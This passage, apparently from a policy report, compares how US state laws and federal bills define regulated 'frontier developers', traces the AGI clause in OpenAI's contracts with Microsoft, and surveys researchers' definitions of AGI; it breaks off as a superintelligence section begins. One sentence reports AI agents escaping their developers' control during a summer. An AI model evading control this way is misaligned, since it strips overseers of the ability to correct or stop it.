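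The leading labs gained most when legislators removed the provision on distilled models, because it had mainly covered those labs' own smaller models, such as a cheap version distilled from a flagship. A firm that cheaply copied a leading model through distillation would not have been a large developer under the first version, because it would not have spent $100 million on frontier models.

New York remained stricter than California in a few respects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers must still report an incident within 72 hours, and large developers must keep the state informed about who owns them. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, although Bullock doubts it can regulate Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could.

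### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definitions but requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have demonstrated competence. Bullock considers the provision well designed but expects it to work badly, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set more precise standards. Auditors may then compete for business by causing developers the least trouble.

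| Law | Model | Company test | Derived models | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for full duties | The developer's own fine-tuning counts; distillation not mentioned | Model reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a framework |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over $100 million spent on frontier models | Distilled models above $5 million | Safety protocol, incident reports, no release of models with unreasonable risk |
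| RAISE Act, 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for full duties | Distillation provision removed | As in California, plus ownership filings and a 72-hour deadline |
| SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for full duties | As in California | As in New York, plus audits of large developers |

Other states are following. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a growing consensus on published safety frameworks and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. This consensus helped developers who wanted one national rule, because Congress now had a text to copy.

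### The $50 million floor

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a policy blueprint. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes its first element as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

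The draft copied much of SB 53, some of it almost word for word. But it would exclude companies with less than $50 million in gross revenue from the definition of "frontier developer", however large their models. Under the state laws, revenue matters only for the extra duties of large developers.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a young AI company can train. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, which a company can raise from investors long before it earns that much from customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A company in that position could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations to the federal government.

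The draft would have suspended, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. FPF expected the clause to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP would thus probably have lost its state duties without gaining federal ones.

Large developers, by contrast, would have had more duties than under any state law. Within a year, and every six months after that, each would have had to hire a licensed *independent verification organization*, a private auditor, to check whether it was complying and whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, would have licensed these auditors and could have ordered extra audits after an incident. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum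 quality for safety frameworks, which would have addressed frameworks like xAI's.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought Congress should reject it as written because it would override too many state laws. Since no earlier statute used the phrase "specifically regulating", courts might have applied it well beyond the three frontier laws. He would have accepted a narrower exchange in which federal audits and reporting replaced the equivalent state rules.

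### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan changed the category within seven weeks, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with three tiers of developer.

| Tier | Company test | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond a model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, annual independent audit, public registration |
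| Very large | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The lowest tier no longer had a revenue floor, so a start-up without customers would owe reports as soon as it crossed the compute threshold. The spending test brought some companies with modest revenue into the middle tier. It counted money spent on AI development however the company recorded it, which made the figure harder to manipulate. About five companies would have been in the top tier.

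Both sponsors presented the bill as narrow. Obernolte emphasised the largest developers, and his Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised it for concentrating on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *What They're Saying*, Trahan collected praise from safety groups and from supporters of light regulation, including Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who liked that the bill would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone".

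Frontier developer status also carried a heavier consequence than in any state. If the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model for 45 days, and then for another 90. But only verification organizations had to warn the department, within 72 hours, and only very large developers had to retain one. The department could therefore suspend a start-up's dangerous model, but nobody outside the company was required to look for the danger.

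The bill narrowed the override of state law to transparency, audits and incident reporting. It also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt developers of ordinary models but could not extend the definition to developers whose efficient models fell below the threshold.

### From disclosure to permission

By December there were three main bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

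Safety advocates had won that last point. In September, after a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, consumer and safety groups had asked senators for binding federal standards that states could exceed. A federal law would therefore no longer replace the state definitions, and a developer would have to check its status under each of them.

The three bills impose very different duties on developers of the most advanced models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards and relies on private verifiers. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

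CAISI could go further under the SAFE AI Act and require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or to limit the inputs they use to develop them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

The boundary of the category matters much more under a law like the MONITOR Act than under SB 53. A start-up wrongly covered by SB 53 would have to file some reports, but one wrongly covered by the MONITOR Act could be barred from selling its product until an official approved it. Wrongly leaving a developer out is also more serious, because a developer just outside the category could release a comparable model immediately and take customers from a competitor still waiting for approval.

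### Three developers compared

Three invented companies show how much the wording of a definition affects who is regulated. The first is a leading American lab with a model trained on 10^27 FLOP, $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years. The second is a start-up that spent $140 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has $60 million in revenue and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years. The third is a Chinese lab that publishes its weights. Its largest model took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or about $112 million at the same price per FLOP. It has spent $800 million on AI development over three years and has $40 million in revenue, of which $5 million comes from the United States.

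| Text | Leading lab | Start-up | Chinese open-weight lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Full duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| RAISE Act, 2026 | Full duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| SB 315 | Full duties and audit | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Great American AI Act | Full duties and audits | Basic duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Top tier | Middle tier, with annual audit | Lowest tier |

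The leading lab has full duties under every text, so its lawyers have more reason to argue about the duties than about the thresholds. The start-up's duties change with almost every draft. It fares best under New York's amendments and worst under the FRONTIER Act, whose spending test would have subjected it to an annual audit that no state requires of it.

The Chinese lab's small American revenue makes no difference under SB 53, because California's test counts gross revenue, not just American sales. Its corporate family matters more, because the family's revenue counts too. An independent lab such as Moonshot has only its own revenue to count, but Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has revenue far above the $500 million threshold. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a large frontier developer from the start.

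So far this is mostly hypothetical. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are far below the American threshold, so training them would not have made the companies behind them frontier developers. An American company that downloads such a model and sells access to it isn't a frontier developer either, because it did not train the model. If a Chinese lab with no American assets crossed the threshold and ignored the law, a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine.

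### Regulating the company instead of the model

Revenue and spending tests make regulation depend partly on a developer's characteristics as a company. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier rules should mainly work this way. Under *entity-based regulation*, the rules would cover a company because of characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research or compute, and would largely address its procedures and activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules for models and uses, but give them less weight.

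The gaps in compute thresholds are a reason to define frontier developers by how much they spend. A company's annual budget doesn't change when its engineers distil a model or find a more efficient architecture. A lab that spends billions of dollars on AI is likely to have powerful models, built by whatever method is currently best.

Companies also do dangerous things between releases, such as using unreleased models internally, storing weights that are a target for theft, and increasingly letting AI carry out their research. A rule that applies only once a model is finished covers these activities late or not at all. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who supports the FRONTIER Act, made the related point that outside evaluation would give the government insight into labs as organisations and into how they use their own models.

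A spending test is also convenient for companies because they know their budgets in advance, do not have to work out their status again for every model, and can run one safety programme for all their models. Small companies can easily tell that they are exempt.

The main objection to entity-based rules is that harm depends on what a model can do, whoever owns it. A ten-person firm that distils a capable model may create the same danger as a company with a billion-dollar budget, but an entity-based rule would not cover the firm. A specialised biological model costs even less to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that the largest companies usually develop new capabilities first, so examining them gives the government an early warning. But that warning does not stop a smaller company from publishing the weights of a similar model a year later.

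A threshold based on company size can also cover the wrong companies. A carmaker may spend more than $1 billion a year on driving software without developing anything like a frontier language model. A law would need to define which research counts, which would give companies a reason to classify some of their spending as something else. They might also divide the work among subsidiaries, which is why California counts affiliates' revenue together.

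In its advice to California's working group on frontier models, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggested that such definitions should track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible. Revenue is a clear measure because accountants already record it, but it tracks risk poorly. Spending on AI tracks risk somewhat better but is less clear. LawAI preferred to use compute as a first filter, combined with exemptions, tiers and tests of what a model can do.

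American legislators have partly followed that advice. They define the regulated category by compute and use company tests mostly to narrow it. A company with a $3 billion research budget and no model above 10^26 FLOP has no frontier duties in California, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would probably cover it. Combining the tests avoids regulating carmakers and small laboratories by mistake, but it has the blind spots of both compute thresholds and revenue tests. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which is covered under either approach.

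### David Sacks and the 10^25 line

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. On 17 October David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked its scope on X. Under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", he wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

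Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Sacks pointed out that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that smaller companies would have to pay for safeguards meant for far more advanced systems, which richer competitors could more easily afford.

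According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in a policy framework it had published in June. That framework (Anthropic, 2026) does use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it covers a company only if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

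If the draft bill kept that second condition, Sacks's description was badly misleading. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so many start-ups could cross the compute threshold, but very few have half a billion dollars in AI revenue. The start-up in the comparison above would be exempt because its $1.2 billion in spending is spread over three years. It would not even have the basic duties that SB 53 gives it. Because the compute threshold is so low, the company test would mostly determine who is regulated, and the framework comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than any of the state laws do.

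Sacks's argument is stronger on the word "eventually". More companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as the industry grows, including software firms far from the frontier. Many of them adapt open-weight models, and the framework does not specify whether a model's original training counts towards the total of a company that fine-tunes it. If it did, a successful software firm could be covered after modest fine-tuning. Anthropic also wants an agency to review the criteria every year and suggests that a capability test may become necessary, which could bring in companies that are now exempt.

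Anthropic's most detailed reply came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government. He called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and criticises his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino mostly addressed a different group of critics, safety advocates who thought the bill too weak. The draft also followed the framework less closely than he implied. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the framework discusses licensing evaluators, whereas the draft would let them certify themselves.

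The safety advocates objected to how the draft would regulate the companies it covered. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. States could not suspend a model on such grounds, and the draft would override their frontier laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state law.

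Sacks therefore objected that the bill covered too many companies, while the safety advocates objected that it asked too little of them. Anthropic stood to gain from the weak requirements if the bill passed unchanged, because any government would have found it harder to stop the company's models. The low compute threshold would have helped Anthropic in the way Sacks suggested only if legislators removed the company test that protected its smaller competitors.

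### Whom the White House accord covers

The federal government has already acted without a statutory definition. Bullock criticises the Trump administration for using powers that Congress designed for other purposes to impose the June export controls on Fable 5, and for giving Anthropic no due process. A statutory category would have protected Anthropic as well as restricting it, because officials would have had to show that the law applied and follow its procedure.

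The White House reached an accord with AI companies in September. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a group that deals with advanced AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The accord is not a statute, so it commits only the leading labs that accepted it. Advocacy groups complained in September that the labs' transparency commitments were voluntary and went only as far as the companies allowed.

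No federal statute defines "frontier developer", and neither the 10^26 FLOP threshold nor the $500 million revenue test in the state laws binds the White House. The hypothetical start-up and the Chinese lab would have no legal duty to hire an auditor by the deadline unless they had agreed to do so. That may not protect an American start-up, because the Fable 5 order showed that the administration can act against a single company without first placing it in a category.

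## 2018–2026: AGI criteria in OpenAI's contracts and in researchers' tests

The state frontier laws classify developers by computing power and revenue, not by whether they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). From 2019 to 2026, however, the rights Microsoft had bought under a private contract with OpenAI depended on whether AGI had been achieved. No other definition of AGI is known to have had contractual consequences on that scale.

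### The Charter and the 2019 licence

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018 when OpenAI was a non-profit, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether physical work counts, which humans the system must outperform, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people at all desk work but could not lay bricks might or might not qualify, depending on how the definition is interpreted.

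In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In its announcement of the deal (2019), OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement, by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, also described AGI in more demanding terms than the Charter. An AGI would master a field to the level of a world expert, and would master more fields than any one person. An undated OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, gives a third description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

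The contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page agreement used the Charter's wording almost exactly.

Ticong (2025) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. If it had done so, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but might have lost access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself.

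A loose test therefore suited OpenAI, which would have regained control of its technology, and a strict one suited Microsoft. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* describes the same incentives. The clause was also meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of a non-profit rather than an investor. But it let one party use a vague criterion to decide when the other party's rights ended.

Microsoft had some protection because it could effectively veto major decisions at OpenAI, including changes to its structure. Court documents examined by GeekWire show that these decisions needed investors' approval, weighted by how much each had invested, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money.

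Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left, also gained from a loose test for AGI. His complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, alleged that OpenAI had already reached the AGI threshold and was keeping the technology for profit. If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft's licence did not cover it. The complaint quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early but "still incomplete" version of AGI.

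### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, relying on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes TechCrunch's summary of the key passage, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total.

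Accounts differ on how the profit test fitted with the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, so that a system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also produce the returns. This would have protected Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could no longer have ended the licence with a capable but unprofitable system. Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration by the board, which would have given OpenAI a second way to end the licence.

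In the passage Willison quotes, the systems needed only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have presented a forecast instead of waiting to earn them. The companies would then have argued about the forecast. The Decoder looked at actual profits and thought the threshold could be many years away, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The profit limits came from OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure of 2019, under which investors could earn a large but limited return and the non-profit would get the rest. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was unimpressed by the limit when the deal was made. She wrote in an email, which GeekWire found, that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

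Evidence from the Musk trial suggests that the test might also have become harder over time. According to California Insider, a Microsoft memo of January 2023 put the company's target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, with the target rising by 20% a year from 2025 in addition to inflation. Four such increases would have brought it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI test was tied to what investors could claim, as the leaked wording implies, it would have risen too, and OpenAI would have needed more profitable systems each year to meet the same definition.

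Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, which is an advantage in a contract, but it is a poor definition of AGI. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, and a system with every human ability could lose money if it cost too much to run.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion if the conversion was not finished by the end of 2025. The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025 that left Microsoft with about 27% of the new corporation.

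*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) set out the main terms of the companies' agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement named neither the panel's members nor the test they would apply.

AGI would also have changed less than before. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would have ended three other things:

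- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to selling programmers' access to it through Azure, its cloud service
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would have ended in 2030 in any case

A strict test still favoured Microsoft on each of these, but the new terms also gave it one reason to want an early declaration of AGI. They allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within compute thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, saying only that they were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

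In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they replaced the arrangement. Under OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the payments at 20% of revenue.

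| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended | Who gained from a strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Charter wording | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's access to new technology | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to earn investors about $100 billion | Accounts differ | Microsoft's access to new technology | Microsoft, if the test was an extra condition |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity, access to research | Mostly Microsoft |
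| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms | Neither |

Willison read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, although the announcement did not say so outright. Brockman later confirmed it. After the change, declaring AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft early. In return, OpenAI got a cap on the total payments and could sell through Microsoft's competitors without having to prove to a panel that it had achieved AGI.

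### What AGI still commits OpenAI to

The Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

Outsiders cannot easily enforce this commitment, because the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and does not name anyone to judge which projects qualify or how likely they are to succeed. A strict definition of AGI makes the commitment less likely to be triggered. So does a claim that OpenAI has already built AGI, because no other project could then build it first.

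In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that dealt less with a future AGI and more with present concerns, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) points out that the principles mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, and omit the Charter's promise to stop competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise.

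The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the 2025 restructuring because they supervise charities. In a letter to California that May, OpenAI relied on its mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Delaware's Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object on several conditions, including that the non-profit would control the new corporation and alone appoint its board. The corporation's mission must also match the non-profit's, according to a summary on Mondaq. In California's agreement with OpenAI (2025), the company promises to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to the non-profit board's ability to advance the mission.

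None of those conditions depends on whether AGI has arrived. The non-profit controls the board whether OpenAI makes a chatbot or a machine that outperforms everyone. The term still matters because the directors must serve a mission that refers to AGI. Here a loose definition works against OpenAI's commercial interests, because an official who thinks the company is neglecting its mission has a stronger case if the company's president believes its current product is AGI.

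### DeepMind's levels

Researchers used the term "artificial general intelligence" long before it had financial consequences. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper that few people noticed. Around 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it as the title for a book that a group was writing about machines with broad abilities, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

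In November 2023 Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which replaced the single threshold with a scale. It rates performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, separately from generality, how many kinds of task it can do. An "emerging" AGI matches or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. A system's level depends on what it can do in tests, regardless of whether it is deployed or makes a profit.

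The scale settled some arguments, because people could agree that a model was at the emerging level even if they disagreed about whether to call it AGI. But the paper did not supply the tests, so someone still had to choose the tasks and measure how skilled adults performed on them.

In 2024 OpenAI introduced its own five-level scale, with AI that could do the work of an organisation at the top. Fortune (2024) noted that DeepMind's scale had no such level, and asked where superintelligence belonged on OpenAI's.

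### "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the tests. The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, which had helped draft California's SB 1047. His 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

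The paper divides these abilities according to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistics on which mental abilities tend to go together. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow this theory. The paper adapts such tests for AI and gives each of ten abilities 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
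|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just heard | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
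| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged" and warn that developers can hide a weakness by using a strength to compensate. For example, a model that cannot remember last week's work can reread all of it before every answer, but this is expensive and stops working when the work goes on for weeks.

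Anyone can grade a model because the paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Without fixed questions, it is harder for a developer to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

The total also depends on the weights. If knowledge, language and mathematics together counted for half and the other seven abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 68%. If long-term memory storage alone counted for half, it would score 32%. Adding the scores also lets strengths make up for a complete failure, whereas multiplying them would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score 90% while unable to store any new memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative measure.

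*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition for taking its list of abilities from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise. But it objects that they still choose the weights, the conditions for memory tests, and how to adapt human tests to machines and add up the results. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system may wait for instructions or must act on its own initiative. The Charter is stricter on this point because it requires "highly autonomous" systems.

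Hendrycks and colleagues reject the profit test because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. In October 2025 they thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Eleven months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack cited by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term.

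Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at stake. By September, a wrong declaration would have cost OpenAI nothing. OpenAI's executives also disagreed with one another. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported the same week that one of them estimated the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year.

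Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the claim to the Charter definition. By that standard the evidence was mixed. Huxiu reported that Astra could work alone for days on tasks that cross several professions, and produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But while it could complete 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, the limit fell to 70 minutes at 80%. Most paid work requires a success rate well above 50%, so the 70-minute figure is more relevant. Astra's score on one set of problems also varied by 37 percentage points depending on the interface it used. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), the educator Stefan Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI", because nobody had shown that it was superior to humans at most economically valuable work.

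Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that other researchers applied different criteria. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats the level of intelligence as separate from generality, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, used Astra and found it faster than him but lacking a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, read far less and still learn better. A machine could equal any human scientist and still not meet Bach's standard.

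Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because Agüera y Arcas requires breadth and Bach requires efficient learning. Continued disagreement therefore does not prove that AGI has yet to arrive, contrary to Huxiu's argument that its arrival would end the dispute.

Brockman's claim had no legal effect. The American government review he mentioned was voluntary, and the EU has no check before release, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Astra's almost certainly did. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 processors. Even if they were no faster than the A100, a chip from 2020, they could perform that many operations in less than four days at full speed.

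### Do the criteria move to suit the speaker?

The contracts are good evidence for the charge that people change the definition of AGI when it suits them. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a profit test without any new finding that tied intelligence to profit. They added the panel while OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and dropped the clause when both wanted predictable terms. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims of an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". That August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and two months later, as The Decoder pointed out, he signed an agreement that depended on it.

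Companies can honestly change a contract whenever both agree. Problems arise when people treat a term negotiated over money as a finding about what a machine can do.

People usually defend changes to AGI criteria by saying that the criteria improve as researchers learn more. Chess once looked like a good test because people who play it well can usually reason about other things too. Chess programs could not, so researchers had good reason to drop the test. Exams have a similar weakness when used to test language models. GPT-5 scored nearly full marks for general knowledge but could not remember a conversation from the day before, a combination no healthy adult has. A definition that requires a separate memory test is therefore better than one that infers memory from knowledge.

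People can also use this reply to defend any choice of criteria, since a sceptic can always add whatever machines still do badly, and a company can drop whatever its model fails. The reply is most convincing when the criteria predate the result and come from someone with no stake in it. The criteria used by Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet that standard, because psychologists had distinguished storing memories from retrieving them long before GPT-5 scored zero on storage. But Hendrycks and colleagues themselves chose to treat rereading old work as a workaround rather than a kind of memory, which keeps scores down.

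Agüera y Arcas has kept the same criterion since 2023, so nobody can accuse him of adjusting it for Astra, but it is loose enough that far weaker models already met it. Brockman is more open to that accusation. In 2019 he described AGI as mastering more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. In 2026 he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

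## 2025–2026: "Superintelligence" in American law and policy

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system beyond AGI, one that exceeds people in nearly every kind of mental work instead of matching them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, much of which is about how people might lose control of such a system.

Since September 2025, American politicians have used "superintelligence" in two opposed ways. Some members of Congress define it narrowly, in bills meant to study, restrict or ban such systems. President Trump has told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, including programs that sort email.

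### Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under their bill, an AI system is an "artificial superintelligence" if it has all of the following abilities, or if somebody could easily modify it to have them:

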